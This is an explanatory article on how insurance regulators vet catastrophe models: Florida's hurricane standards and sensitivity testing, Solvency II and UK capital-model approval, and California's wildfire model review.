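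Even for that purpose, the test can detect only large errors, because the historical average depends heavily on a few bad years. With the toy catalogue's 57% standard error, a simulated average could be twice the historical one and still fall within the margin of error. A whole state's losses come from many more kinds of storm, so the real margin is probably narrower, but the test would still miss errors that matter to someone paying the premium.

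### Stronger houses must not cost more

Standard A-8, which needs no historical record, requires losses to have a logical relationship to risk. With everything else equal, a loss cost must not rise when a house has better materials or storm protection, or when building codes are enforced more strictly, and it must fall when the deductible rises. Loss costs should also generally be lower for masonry houses than for wood-frame ones, for inland counties than for coastal ones, and for newer construction than for older. Every valid Florida ZIP code must have a loss cost above zero.

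The organisation demonstrates this in Form A-6 by placing identical insurance policies at a grid of locations and changing the deductible, year of construction, building strength or number of storeys, one at a time. It also plots the losses for one type of strong house against distance from the coast. The Professional Team looks for reversals and asks the organisation to justify them.

These checks are good at finding mistakes. If a programmer has swapped two building codes in a table, or if the model treats a missing roof age as a new roof, the modeled losses may move in the wrong direction, and a reviewer can see that something is wrong without data from a hurricane. The checks are much less useful for judging whether the size of a change is right. A model that reduces losses by 1% for storm shutters and one that reduces them by 40% both pass, although the difference matters to a homeowner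 deciding whether to buy shutters.

### One hundred versions of the same storm

Standards S-2 and S-3 deal with sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis. The main tool for both is Form S-6, which is unrelated to standard S-6. The organisation runs its model on storms specified by the Florida Commission, using 100 random combinations of inputs for each of categories 1, 3 and 5.

| Input | Meaning | Category 1 range | Category 5 range |
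|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | Air pressure at the centre; lower means stronger | 975–990 millibars | 900–920 millibars |
| Storm radius | Distance from the centre to the strongest winds | 12–40 miles | 5–25 miles |
| Forward speed | How fast the whole storm moves | 10–20 mph | 10–20 mph |
| Wind-shape parameter | How the wind varies with distance from the centre | The organisation's own | The organisation's own |
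| Conversion factor | Ratio of wind at ground level to wind higher up | 0.80–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Far-field pressure | Air pressure outside the storm | 1006–1020 millibars | 1006–1020 millibars |

The combinations come from Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides the range of each input into 100 equally likely slices, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of the different inputs at random, so 100 runs cover the full range of every input. Helton and Davis (2001), in *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*, found that such samples tended to give more stable results than purely random ones.

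Each simulated hurricane moves due west across the coast near Miami, and the model follows it for 12 hours. The form sets out a grid of 840 points about three miles apart, 682 of them on land. Each land point has the same imaginary house, a one-storey masonry building from 1995 with a gable roof and no shutters, insured for $100,000 with no deductible. The total insured value is $68.2 million.

For each run, the organisation adds up the losses at the 682 points and divides the total by the insured value of $68.2 million. In the sample rows that illustrate the format, one category 5 storm causes losses of $4,767,326 (6.99% of the insured value), nearly twice the $2,531,948 (3.71%) caused by another category 5 storm on the same path. The full exercise produces 300 of these totals, plus an average loss at every land point for each category.

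### Two ways to rank the inputs

Modellers then need to know which inputs cause the spread. Ronald Iman, Mark Johnson and Tom Schroeder showed how to find out in Southwest Technology Consultants' *Professional Team Demonstration Uncertainty/Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), which the Florida Commission funded and still cites for its formulas.

For sensitivity, the analyst fits a straight-line equation to the 100 results for one storm category, where Y is the loss and each X is an input:

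Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + b₆X₆

The coefficients b can't be compared directly, since some are per millibar and others per mile. The analyst therefore rescales each one by the standard deviations (s) of the input and the loss, which gives the standardized regression coefficient:

SRCⱼ = bⱼ × s(Xⱼ) / s(Y)

A coefficient of 0.5 means the loss rises by half a standard deviation when the input rises by one standard deviation. A negative coefficient means the loss falls when the input rises.

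Uncertainty analysis measures how much narrower the spread of losses would be if someone discovered the true value of an input. The answer is the expected percentage reduction in variance (variance is the square of the standard deviation):

EPRⱼ = 100 × Var(E[Y | Xⱼ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xⱼ] is the average loss for a given value of the input. If that average changes a lot as the input changes, learning the input's value would remove much of the uncertainty. For example, suppose the output is the sum of four independent inputs, uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and 0 to 4. Their variances are 1/12, 4/12, 9/12 and 16/12, which total 30/12. Learning the value of the widest input would reduce the variance by 16/30, or 53.3%, and learning the narrowest would reduce it by only 3.3%, so research money would do the most good if spent on the widest.

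Real hurricane models are too complicated for exact calculation, so the form uses an approximation. The organisation varies one input across its 100 values while holding the others at their averages, then divides the variance of the resulting losses by the variance from the original runs. In the 2001 demonstration, this approximation gave 118.7% for one input at one location, although the true value cannot exceed 100%.

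The Florida Commission publishes results from a demonstration with the current six inputs:

| Input | SRC, category 1 | SRC, category 5 | EPR, category 1 | EPR, category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | −0.39 | −0.13 | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| Storm radius | 0.44 | 0.94 | 16.9% | 88.7% |
| Forward speed | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wind-shape parameter | 0.60 | 0.11 | 37.6% | 1.7% |
| Conversion factor | 0.36 | 0.34 | 15.0% | 12.8% |
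| Far-field pressure | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The Professional Team produced these numbers with a stand-in vulnerability function because companies' own functions are trade secrets. The Florida Commission cautions that a real model may give very different results. The stand-in function in the 2001 demonstration assumed no damage at 50 mph and total destruction at 140 mph, with a cubic rise in between.

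The wind-shape parameter has the most influence on losses in a category 1 storm, with a coefficient of 0.60, while the storm radius has the most in a category 5 storm, with a coefficient of 0.94. A likely reason is that a category 5 hurricane destroys houses wherever its strongest winds pass, so the loss depends mostly on how wide that area is, whereas much of the wind in a category 1 storm is near the speed at which damage begins, so small differences in wind determine whether a house is damaged. Modellers who studied only weak storms would therefore learn little about what drives losses in strong ones.

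The two measures usually agree, but a coefficient near zero doesn't prove that an input is unimportant. In the 2001 demonstration, forward speed had almost no linear influence on the wind at one location two hours into a category 5 storm, yet it accounted for 97.6% of the uncertainty. The eye was almost directly overhead at that time. A slightly faster storm would have put the location in the strong winds behind the eye, and a slightly slower one would have put it in the strong winds ahead. The wind rose either way, so a straight line through the results was flat. The straight-line equation explained 98.8% of the variation in wind an hour earlier, but only 4.2% at that hour.

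### Why all the inputs change at once

The Florida Commission rejects sensitivity tests that change one input at a time while holding the others fixed, because they miss interactions and correlations between inputs.

Changing one input at a time can give the wrong loss when inputs interact. If the loss is the product of two inputs, each with a normal value of 1 and a high value of 2, raising either alone takes the loss from 1 to 2. An analyst who changed one at a time might therefore expect a loss of 3 with both high, but it would be 4. In a hurricane, pressure and radius probably interact too, because a larger area of strong wind does more harm when the wind is stronger. Inputs also tend to be correlated. In the Florida Commission's category 5 samples, the lowest pressures tend to come with smaller radii (a rank correlation of 0.3), and an analyst who ignored this would test too many storms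 that are both extremely intense and extremely wide.

### The ranges decide the ranking

Both measures depend on how far the analyst lets each input vary, as well as on the hurricane model itself. In the four-input example, if the narrowest range were 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, that input's share of the variance would rise from 3.3% to 12.1%, and the share of the input with the widest range would fall from 53.3% to 48.5%, even though the equation had not changed. An analyst who was overconfident about an input, and so gave it too narrow a range, would underestimate its importance.

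Modellers commonly fixed far-field pressure at 1013 millibars, and none had varied it in their submissions under the 2000 standards. When Southwest Technology Consultants fixed it at 1016 instead, the average loss from a category 1 storm in the stand-in model more than doubled, from $14,739 to $34,981. At 1020 it was $83,021. The extra three millibars raise the peak wind of a typical category 1 storm only from about 85 to 90 mph, but damage where the wind is strongest rises by over 40% because the damage curve is cubic, and many more houses suffer losses above the deductible.

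In that demonstration, far-field pressure accounted for 28.8% of the uncertainty in category 1 losses. In the current published results it accounts for 1.4%, although its range is now more than twice as wide. The ranges for central pressure and storm radius are also wider, the number of inputs has grown from four to six, and the calculation has changed.

Form S-6 cannot show the effect of an input it leaves out. It has no input for how often category 5 hurricanes occur, because every run starts with the storm already on its way, and it has none for where the storm goes. Hurricane Charley showed how much a storm's path can matter. *Sensitivity Analysis for Computer Model Projections of Hurricane Losses* (Iman, Johnson and Watson, 2005) reports that real-time estimates of Charley's cost grew from $2–3 billion to a brief peak of $50 billion in August 2004, as the storm intensified and seemed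 to be heading for the Tampa Bay area, before it struck further south. S-2 and S-3 ask organisations to describe other influences on their results, but outside Form S-6 the organisations choose which ones to study.

### Who has to file the form

Under the 2025 standards, an organisation must file Form S-6 only if it is new or has changed its wind model in a way that could affect the conclusions of the sensitivity analysis. The Professional Team reviews other organisations' own analyses during on-site visits.

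Every organisation will have to file Form S-6 under the 2027 standards, and at least once in every two revisions after that. The first complete set should therefore arrive with the submissions due in late 2028. This may be the most useful change for outsiders, because organisations cannot keep the form secret and will all have run the same storms over the same houses. Such files could be used to compare models, as was already noted in the 2001 demonstration.

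S-2 and S-3 require an organisation to have done the analysis and taken "appropriate action", and to justify whatever it did or decided not to do. They set no score that a model must reach. If an organisation finds that its model's loss estimates depend heavily on a poorly known input, it can pass by explaining why it did not change the model.

### Errors that the model and the test share

All of these tests compare a model's results with something else, so they miss any error that is present on both sides of the comparison. This happens when the historical average uses the model's own vulnerability functions. It can also happen with claims data, because the Florida Commission expects modellers to develop their vulnerability functions partly from insurance claims, and S-5 then tests the model against claims. If both sets of claims come from the same hurricanes, a good match may only show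 that the modellers fitted the data well.

The usual remedy is to build the model on some of the data and test it on the rest. This works where data are plentiful, as with damage to masonry houses in moderate winds, but category 5 landfalls are too rare. The first 62 years of the reference set contain one, and the remaining 63 contain two. If the rate had stayed at one every 62 years, there would still be about a 27% chance of two or more in the second period, so the result is little evidence for or against a model built on the first.

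Climate change makes the problem harder. Some organisations adjust the historical storms to reflect a changed climate, and under S-1 they may show that their model agrees with the adjusted set. The test then partly compares the model with the organisation's own assumption. The Florida Commission makes these organisations report storm frequencies with and without the adjustment, so reviewers can see how large it is. But a good fit can't show that the adjustment is correct. Even without an adjustment, modellers disagree about which years of history are the best guide to the future.

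Modellers start from the same reference set and have to be consistent with the same scientific literature, so several models may agree only because they share the same mistake. Before Hurricane Andrew, a model that assumed builders followed building codes could have satisfied every rule in A-8, with lower losses for newer houses and for stricter codes, and still have been far too optimistic, because builders had ignored the codes. Form S-6 specifies even the nails in the roof of its imaginary house, 6 inches apart at the edges of each panel and 12 inches apart in the middle. Simulating thousands of storms over that house would not show how many real roofs have nails missing.

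## How do solvency supervisors approve the models that set an insurer's capital?

Solvency supervisors approve an insurer's use of a model, not the model itself. An insurer in the EU or the UK that wants to calculate its required capital with its own model has to convince its supervisor that managers rely on the model, that independent staff have checked it and that the company understands any part it bought. A vendor's catastrophe model is often one of those parts. The supervisor expects the insurer to correct the vendor's results where it has good reason, whereas a Florida insurer filing household rates is not allowed to correct them.

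### Capital for a 1-in-200 year

The main law of the European system, Solvency II, is Directive 2009/138/EC. It sets each insurer's required capital at the Value-at-Risk of its own funds (roughly, its assets minus its liabilities) with 99.5% confidence over one year. An insurer that holds exactly the required amount should therefore have a 1-in-200 chance of losing all of it within a year. The toy catalogue was most sensitive to a wrong storm rate at this 1-in-200 level. The calculation must cover insurance losses, falls in the value of investments, defaults by companies that owe the insurer money, and operational failures.

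An insurer can calculate its capital with a standard formula, whose design is the same for every company, or with an internal model that its supervisor has approved. The standard formula sets a charge for each type of risk and then combines the charges, on the reasoning that the worst year for floods is unlikely to be the worst year for everything else too:

Capital = √(sum over all pairs i, j of Corrᵢⱼ × Cᵢ × Cⱼ)

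Each C is a charge, and Corr is the assumed correlation between two risks (1 for a risk paired with itself). Suppose an insurer has a flood charge of €300 million and a charge of €400 million for everything else, with a correlation of 0.25 between them. The combined charge is €557 million, less than the €700 million sum. If a new flood model halved the flood charge, the total would fall by 17%, to €461 million. For a reinsurer that covers little except catastrophes, the total would fall by almost 50%.

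An internal model can cover all of an insurer's risks or only some. A partial model might replace just the catastrophe charge, which the insurer by default combines with the other charges using the standard formula. After approval, an insurer in the EU can return to the standard formula only for a good reason and with the supervisor's consent, so it can't use whichever method gives the lower figure each year. Supervisors can require an internal model if the standard formula fits an insurer badly.

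### What the insurer has to show

Articles 120 to 126 of the directive set out the tests. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to an insurer that has bought a flood model.

| Article | Test | What the insurer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Use | Managers rely on the flood results, for example when they buy reinsurance |
| 121 | Statistical quality | The data are accurate, complete and appropriate, and each assumption has a justification |
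| 122 | Calibration | The capital figure protects customers as well as 99.5% confidence over one year would |
| 123 | Profit and loss attribution | The model's risk categories explain where profits and losses came from |
| 124 | Validation | Staff regularly compare results with experience and test the key assumptions |
| 125 | Documentation | The documents cover theory, data and the circumstances in which the model works badly |
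| 126 | External models | The bought model meets all the tests above |

The use test has no counterpart in Florida. An insurer would like a low capital figure, but if it also uses the model to decide how much reinsurance to buy and how many houses to cover along one river, a model that understates floods will leave it short of protection. This gives the insurer a reason not to understate the risk. The test is much less effective if the managers sincerely believe the model's low estimates.

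The EU's more detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), require an insurer's board to discuss the model's results regularly and the people who run the company to know the model's general method and limitations. The UK supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. The PRA may speak to the non-executive directors, individually or together, to find out whether a board understands its model.

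The directive's statistical quality standards prescribe no particular method, but the delegated regulation requires an insurer to justify each assumption, explain why it did not use the relevant alternatives, and identify the circumstances in which the assumption would be false. The insurer must also adjust its forecast for model and estimation errors "wherever possible".

The validation rules require insurers to compare model results with experience at least once a year, "to the extent that data are reasonably available". Hardly any data are available for a 1-in-200 loss. If an insurer's real chance of exceeding its capital figure were 1 in 50 a year, four times the model's estimate, it would still have an 82% chance of not exceeding it in ten years. As in Florida, most of the useful evidence concerns ordinary losses. The insurer must also run the model repeatedly on the same inputs to see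 whether the results are stable, test how much they change when key assumptions change, and explain any large changes.

Another exercise is the reverse stress test, in which the insurer assumes it has failed and identifies the most probable events that could have caused the failure. An analyst might find that floods on two particular rivers in the same month would make the insurer fail, and the company can act on that even if nobody knows whether the chance of such floods is 1 in 150 or 1 in 400.

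Profit and loss attribution checks a model against an insurer's results in ordinary years. Suppose the insurer lost €40 million on home insurance last year, and the risk categories in its model account for only €25 million. The remaining €15 million suggests that a risk is missing from the model. The delegated regulation lists unexplained profits and losses among the indicators an insurer should use in its quarterly check of whether the model covers all material risks.

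### A bought flood model on its way to approval

If the insurer above gets its €300 million flood charge from a vendor's model, it must document why it preferred an outside model to building its own, which alternatives it considered and why it chose this vendor. Under the delegated regulation, it must also show a "detailed understanding" of the vendor's model and its limitations. Stating that most of the industry uses the same vendor would not meet that requirement.

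Its staff then find that the model omits flooding from overloaded drains. The insurer has paid about €15 in claims for this kind of flooding for every €100 it has paid for river flooding, so they raise the vendor's figure by 15%, to €345 million. With the other risks included, the capital requirement rises from €557 million to €590 million.

People who neither built nor run the model have to validate it, including the adjustment. They would probably ask why a ratio from ordinary years should hold in a 1-in-200 flood. Nobody may know, so the insurer also tries 5% and 25%, which give totals of €568 million and €613 million. It can then tell the supervisor how much the total depends on the assumption. If the validators are outside consultants, the insurer's assessment of their independence has to consider how it pays them and what other work they do for it.

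The insurer's board approves the application, and the supervisor has six months from receiving a complete one to decide. The supervisor must give reasons for a rejection. It also approves a policy for changing the model, which separates major changes from minor ones. The insurer needs permission for each major change but not for minor ones. When the vendor releases a new version of the flood model, the insurer works out whether the change is major or minor. Each insurer's policy sets its own limits, whereas Florida applies one set to every modelling organisation. If a major change, or several minor ones together, has a material effect, the insurer must compare the results before and after the change for the same date.

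If the supervisor later concludes that the model no longer fits the company's risks, it can demand extra capital, known as a capital add-on. The legal text in *Capital add-on*, from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, limits this to "exceptional circumstances" and lists the cases. The supervisor recalculates the requirement as if the model reflected the company's actual risks, and the add-on is the difference (EIOPA, *Calculation of add-ons in relation to deviations from SCR assumptions*). If the recalculated figure is at least 10% higher, the supervisor must treat the gap as significant unless it has strong evidence otherwise (Better Regulation, *Article 279 Add-ons in relation to deviations from Solvency Capital Requirement assumptions*, 2015).

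Suppose the supervisor decides that the flood charge should be €480 million because the insurer assumed that river defences would hold. The total requirement rises by 18%, from €590 million to €697 million, and the add-on is €107 million. If the right flood charge were only 20% above the insurer's own, at €414 million, the total would rise by 9% and the presumption would not apply. A fairly large error in a catastrophe model can therefore have a small effect on a diversified company's total requirement.

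### One model, many approved answers

Two insurers can buy the same vendor's flood model, adjust it differently and both receive approval. One might raise the losses because it covers old farmhouses, while the other might lower them because it covers upper-floor flats. Florida law prohibits such adjustments, but a solvency supervisor may see them as a sign that each insurer has thought about its own business. An insurer that knew of an error in the vendor's results and didn't correct for it would breach the rule on adjusting for errors.

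The difference probably arises because one process concerns premiums and the other concerns capital. A fair premium for a house shouldn't depend much on which company insures it, but a company's chance of surviving a very bad year depends on exactly what it covers and whether its managers would notice problems early.

The European approach has drawbacks. Because the tests apply to the insurer, the vendor does not have to open its code to a team of specialists, as it would in Florida. Instead, each insurer has to learn enough about the model to defend it, even if other insurers have already done so for the same model. A small insurer may not employ anyone who could find a fault in the hydrology of a vendor's flood model, and the vendor has trade secrets to protect from its customers as well as its rivals.

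An insurer can also use adjustments to lower its capital requirement. The main safeguards are the written justification, the independent validators and the supervisor's questions. A downward adjustment is easy to assess when it is based on thousands of claims, but much harder when it is based on an expert's opinion about the worst floods, which have the most effect on the capital figure.

### The UK since the end of 2024

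The UK kept the 99.5% standard after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on models, and the new rules took effect on December 31, 2024. The PRA's *PS2/24* (2024) presents them as a way to maintain robust standards with fewer prescriptive requirements.

The biggest change is that a model no longer has to meet every requirement. Under the PRA Rulebook's *Solvency Capital Requirement* section on internal models, a firm may apply if it states which requirements its model fails, how and why. The PRA can then grant permission with a safeguard attached. The firm must make all reasonable efforts to fix the underlying limitation and report its progress if the PRA asks.

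Actuarial Post's *What does Solvency UK mean for GI Internal Models* notes that limitations like these would previously have led to a refusal. In its example, a firm may write new business despite limited data, but probably only up to a certain amount. Extra capital can also be a safeguard. The PRA now accepts that a capital add-on may need to change with a firm's risks instead of staying fixed, according to Hymans Robertson's *Newsflash PRA Policy Statement 2 24 on Solvency UK Reform*.

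For models bought from vendors, the UK has replaced the requirement for "detailed understanding" with one for "sufficient understanding". The firm has to know enough to offer "meaningful challenge" and to explain how the bought part helps it meet the rules. This standard is more realistic for a firm that will never see the vendor's code, but it is also easier to meet by presenting well.

The PRA (2024) also expects a senior manager, usually the chief risk officer, to sign a statement each year that the firm meets the requirements or has a credible plan to deal with any it does not meet. Where flaws in the data are unavoidable, firms should make appropriate adjustments and justify any expert judgement. The rules now refer to "model limitation adjustments", and firms have until December 31, 2026 to add procedures for these to their change policies without prior approval. They must apply to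 the PRA before that date to include the new procedures in their permissions.

The UK has dropped one of the European tests, profit and loss attribution, which had its own chapter in an earlier version of the PRA Rulebook. Firms must instead explain each year, with evidence, why their capital requirement has changed, and they have had to send this analysis to the PRA since the first financial year ending on or after December 31, 2025. Attribution compares the model with what actually happened to the company, while the new analysis compares the model's latest result with its previous one. UK firms must still test their results against experience as part of validation, but they no longer have to trace every major unit's profits and losses back to the model's categories.

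### Amendments in the EU

According to Forvis Mazars' *The Solvency II revision*, the EU's amended rules are due to apply from 2027, and the European Commission published the accompanying changes to the delegated regulation on February 18, 2026. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) says the reform aims partly to remove "unjustified layers of prudence". The main changes to capital charges it lists concern shares and securitised debt.

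The most important change for internal models is that the amending directive, also on EUR-Lex, requires every insurer with an approved model to estimate every two years the capital requirement the standard formula would have given. Supervisors can ask for the estimate more often. Until now, they have needed a reasoned decision to require this calculation. EIOPA must also review the standard formula's methods and assumptions by January 29, 2030, and every five years after that.

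### Drift after approval

Supervisors want the standard formula figure because an approved model can drift, meaning that its capital figure falls over the years without a matching fall in risk. This can happen without anyone cheating, because an insurer's staff have more reason to look for errors that make capital too high than too low, and so will tend to find more of them. Each correction may be justified and small enough to count as minor.

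The PRA proposed to watch for drift by comparing each firm's model with measures from outside the model, according to Actuarial Post's *PRA consultation paper on SolvencyII approved internal model*. These measures include the standard formula, the firm's premiums after reinsurance and its expected future payments to customers.

| | At approval | Four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Capital from the internal model | €400 million | €380 million |
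| Capital from the standard formula | €500 million | €575 million |
| Premiums after reinsurance | €1,000 million | €1,250 million |
| Model capital as a share of the standard formula | 80% | 66% |
| Model capital as a share of premiums | 40% | 30% |

These figures justify questions but don't prove that the model has become too lenient. The insurer might have moved into business for which the standard formula requires too much capital, or expanded in regions where a flood is unlikely to hit all its customers at once. These explanations would be less convincing if most insurers' ratios fell together.

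Comparing firms with each other is harder, because one company may need less capital simply by insuring safer houses. Supervisors can require firms to run their models on the same benchmark portfolio, with outside data, so that any difference comes from the models. Under the directive, the purpose is to check a model's calibration and whether its specification is "in line with generally accepted market practice". A model with unusually low estimates will stand out. But if ten insurers use the same vendor's model, their agreement is little evidence that the model is right, and an insurer that departed from it for good reasons might be the one that has to justify its results.

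The public sees little of this process. A UK firm sends its yearly analysis of change to the PRA, whereas Florida publishes every accepted model's loss costs by ZIP code. The PRA's *SoP3/24* (2024) describes the Internal Model Ongoing Review, a continuing programme for reviewing approved models. The PRA intends to publish a report in 2027 on its use of safeguards.

### Cyber attacks and terrorism

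Insurers also use catastrophe models for cyber attacks and terrorism, where the loss history is short and attackers adapt to defences. Articles 120 to 126, the delegated regulation's chapter on internal models and the UK rules have no special test for either. The insurer has to meet the same requirements as for floods, although some of them are poorly suited to these risks.

The rules on data, for example, require historical records long enough to show the characteristics of a risk and any trends. A hurricane modeller has 125 years of landfalls and can assume that storms do not adapt to defences. Data on deliberate attacks can be scarce, and can also become misleading because attackers do adapt. If a city puts barriers around its main station, terrorists may choose a hotel instead, and the historical record then overstates the danger at the station and understates it at the hotel. Similarly,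 when a software company fixes a flaw, it changes the odds of an attack through that flaw, but attackers will look for another.

An insurer must therefore rely more on expert judgement, so the rules on assumptions become more important than the rules on data. The duty to state when an assumption would be false is especially useful here. A cyber modeller who assumes that one attack will disable at most 5% of customers could name the circumstances in which this fails, such as a flaw in software that half of the customers use. The supervisor can then ask how many customers use the same software, which is a factual question. The reverse stress test is useful for the same reason, since an insurer can identify a shared supplier whose failure would ruin it even if nobody agrees on how likely that failure is.

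For buildings, the standard formula largely avoids estimating probabilities. Its fire charge, which also covers explosions and terrorist attacks, is the total sum insured in the insurer's largest concentration of buildings within a radius of 200 metres. An insurer can calculate this from its own records without predicting what terrorists will do. But distance doesn't show which customers could suffer cyber losses together, because one attack can hit customers on different continents if they use the same software.

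A full internal model has to cover every material risk, so an insurer that uses one must include cyber once it becomes material. The PRA normally expects firms to treat adding a new risk as a major change, which requires permission. A firm may be able to justify treating it as minor if the new risk falls within a sub-module of a risk the model already includes and the effect is below the firm's own threshold for major changes. An insurer could try this argument for cyber if its model already covers man-made catastrophes. Its cyber business might then grow for some time before the supervisor examined the assumptions closely.

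The UK's safeguards seem well suited to these risks. A supervisor who doubts a cyber model could refuse permission, which would leave the insurer with a standard formula that may fit cyber even less well. The supervisor could instead approve the model but require extra capital, or limit how much cyber cover the firm may sell until it has better data. A sales limit is more robust, because the supervisor would need the doubtful model, or a better one, to work out how much extra capital is enough.

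## How do other regulators vet catastrophe models?

Few regulators have a standing expert panel like Florida's, or the power European regulators have to approve an insurer's entire capital model. In California, one official reviews a wildfire model before insurers may rely on it confidentially. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) trains and advises state regulators, who make their own decisions. Florida also pays for its own hurricane model, which its regulator can compare with commercial models.

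| | California's wildfire review | NAIC | Florida's public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | The vendor's model, through documents, demonstrations and test cases | No formal examination for premiums | An insurer's rate filing, by comparison with the public model |
| By whom | The department's Model Advisor, with members of the public taking part | Each state's own staff, with training and tools from the NAIC | The state's Office of Insurance Regulation |
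| In public? | Mostly private until an insurer files a rate based on the model | Depends on the state | Insurers can see all the model's assumptions |
| What a pass allows | Insurers may file rates with the model for four years | There is no pass | The filing faces fewer questions |

### Why California priced wildfires from past claims

California regulates home insurance under Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988. Insurers need the commissioner's approval to change a rate, and the law applies the same three tests as Florida's. It also makes public the information that insurers submit to support a rate.

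For wildfires, California's rules told insurers to average at least twenty years of claims, much as American actuaries did for hurricanes before Andrew. Suppose an insurer pays $20 million in wildfire claims in each of nineteen years and $1 billion in the twentieth. Its twenty-year average is $69 million. The bad year raises the average by $49 million for two decades and then drops out, even if the brush around the houses has grown thicker. The average also responds slowly when the hazard changes. Southern California is among the places where days of fire weather have increased most since the early 1970s, according to research that the NAIC cites.

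After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, insurers in California stopped judging earthquake risk from claims alone, but they continued to set wildfire premiums that way. The San Francisco Standard's *California insurance market is ‘in chaos.’ Can the new chief fix it?* (2024) described California as the last state to allow catastrophe models in rates. Opponents feared that models would raise premiums. Another obstacle was probably the rule that made insurers' filings public, because vendors treat their methods as trade secrets.

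### Models in exchange for more policies

Several large insurers stopped writing new home policies in California, arguing that premiums based on past claims no longer covered the risk. In December 2024, Ricardo Lara, the insurance commissioner, responded with rules that let insurers use approved rates based on wildfire models and include the cost of reinsurance. In return, insurers must commit to covering more homes in areas the department classes as distressed. The usual target for a large company is 85% of its statewide market share, so an insurer with 10% of the state's home market would aim to cover 8.5% of the homes in those areas. A company far below the target can instead commit to growing there by 5% over two years.

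No other state attaches such a condition to catastrophe models, according to the California Department of Insurance (2025). The condition is unrelated to a model's accuracy. Lara argued that he could not force insurers to write policies, so permission to use models was one of the few things he could offer them in exchange.

Critics thought Lara conceded too much to insurers. John Garamendi, a former commissioner, accused him of giving them whatever they wanted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. wildfires up the pressure on California's insurance commissioner over industry ties* (2025). The newspaper also reported that Lara had accepted campaign contributions from insurers in the past and met with them behind closed doors while drafting the reforms. Lara disputed the accusation.

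Some firefighters saw another benefit. Dave Winnacker, a fire chief east of San Francisco, said that models could give credit for what homeowners and fire departments do to reduce risk, and for the number of firefighters nearby. An average of past claims can't account for these things on a particular street.

### The pre-application review

The review is called the pre-application required information determination. Its formal purpose is to decide which information about a model an insurer must file when relying on it. To do this, the Model Advisor, a department official named Kara Voss, also checks the model against the state's standards.

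Moody's, for instance, petitioned for a review on January 3, 2025. Voss granted the petition on January 17, and the department posted her ruling on January 23. Members of the public then had five business days to ask to take part. A consumer group, a RAND economist and Stanford researchers were among those who asked, and the review began on February 21.

The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025), which concerns Verisk's model, sets out the rest of the process:

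1. The Model Advisor publishes a checklist of technical guidelines, the information the vendor must disclose and the tests the model will face.
2. The vendor supplies confidential documents on its methods, inputs, outputs, security and version control.
3. The vendor presents the model in a series of meetings, first in outline, then as a customer would use it, and then one component at a time. Participants can ask questions.
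4. The Model Advisor supplies input data and instructions for test cases, which show how far losses move when the vegetation, the building, its plot or the policy terms change.
5. The Model Advisor specifies the information that insurers will have to file.

California's standards require established scientific methods and the best available information. Florida requires a model to reflect a building's protective features, such as a stronger roof, while California also requires a wildfire model to account for measures that reduce risk across communities and landscapes, such as forest management and prescribed burning. A model must meet this requirement even if it predicts total losses well.

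The department said Verisk's test results "logically align" with the company's description of its methods. This is similar to Florida's check that stronger houses don't cost more to insure, and neither check can catch a wrong rate of extreme events. Those rates are hard to estimate for wildfires because people start 85–90% of them nationwide, so a modeller has to predict carelessness and arson as well as weather.

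| Model | Review began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk, version 4.0.0 | February 20, 2025 | Passed July 24, 2025, after 13 meetings |
| Moody's, version 2.0 | February 21, 2025 | Passed; company announcement August 4, 2025 |
| Karen Clark & Company, version 3.0 | February 27, 2025 | Passed July 31, 2025, after 10 meetings |
| Cotality, version 22.1 | March 3, 2025 | Declined May 30, 2025 |
| Cotality, version 25.1 | January 5, 2026 | Still under review in April 2026 |

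### What passing and failing mean

A determination lasts four years if the vendor makes no substantive change to the model, so Verisk's runs until July 2029. An insurer that uses the model must file the specified information, which then becomes public. The Model Advisor keeps a copy to check that the insurer has filed the right material.

This arrangement reconciles trade secrets with Proposition 103. During the review, the vendor gives its documents to the Model Advisor, and the department maintains that nothing has yet gone to the commissioner. The public eventually sees the set of documents the Model Advisor specifies, which need not include everything she read. Her choice of documents therefore matters about as much as her opinion of the model.

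The California Department of Insurance's *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025) ended Cotality's first review early. In it, Voss noted that the company had released this version of its model in 2022, quoted the requirements on scientific methods and mitigation, and concluded that she could not specify any set of required information for it. She did not say what was missing because her reasons rested on confidential documents. Cotality could petition again with a new version, and did so that November.

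California insurers may still file rates based on the rejected version, whereas Florida law limits insurers to accepted models. But the California insurers would have to publish whatever the commissioner asked to know about the model, with no list settled in advance. Few vendors would want their customers to do that, so rejection may keep a model out of use almost as effectively as a ban.

### Consumer Watchdog's objections

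The most persistent critic of the review is Consumer Watchdog, a Los Angeles group whose founder wrote Proposition 103. In its petition to join the review of the Moody's model, Consumer Watchdog (2025) complained that the department had given almost no public notice. The group learned of Moody's request only by searching the department's website after reading in the trade press about another company's request.

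It also asked for much more than presentations, including an unrestricted copy of the model that its own experts could test. Its other requests included the variables that Moody's had considered and rejected, the margins of error, the model's sensitivity to each input and to interactions between inputs, and its performance on actual California wildfires.

Voss (2025) admitted the group to the review but rejected most of its complaints. The department had announced in December 2024 that it would accept petitions, had linked the relevant page from its homepage, and had posted the Moody's petition the day it arrived. The regulation gives the Model Advisor authority to "control the course" of a review, and she considered the manner of public notice to be within her discretion. The group would have to explain why each of its technical requests was necessary.

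The department has the stronger argument on notice, since the group found the petition and met the deadline. The request for a copy of the model is more important. A participant who can only watch a demonstration sees only the examples the vendor chose and the Model Advisor's test cases. With a copy, an outside expert could run the model on the neighbourhoods that burned in January 2025, or on ones that have never burned, and look for unexpected results. The department's account of the Verisk review describes questions and feedback from participants but no independent runs.

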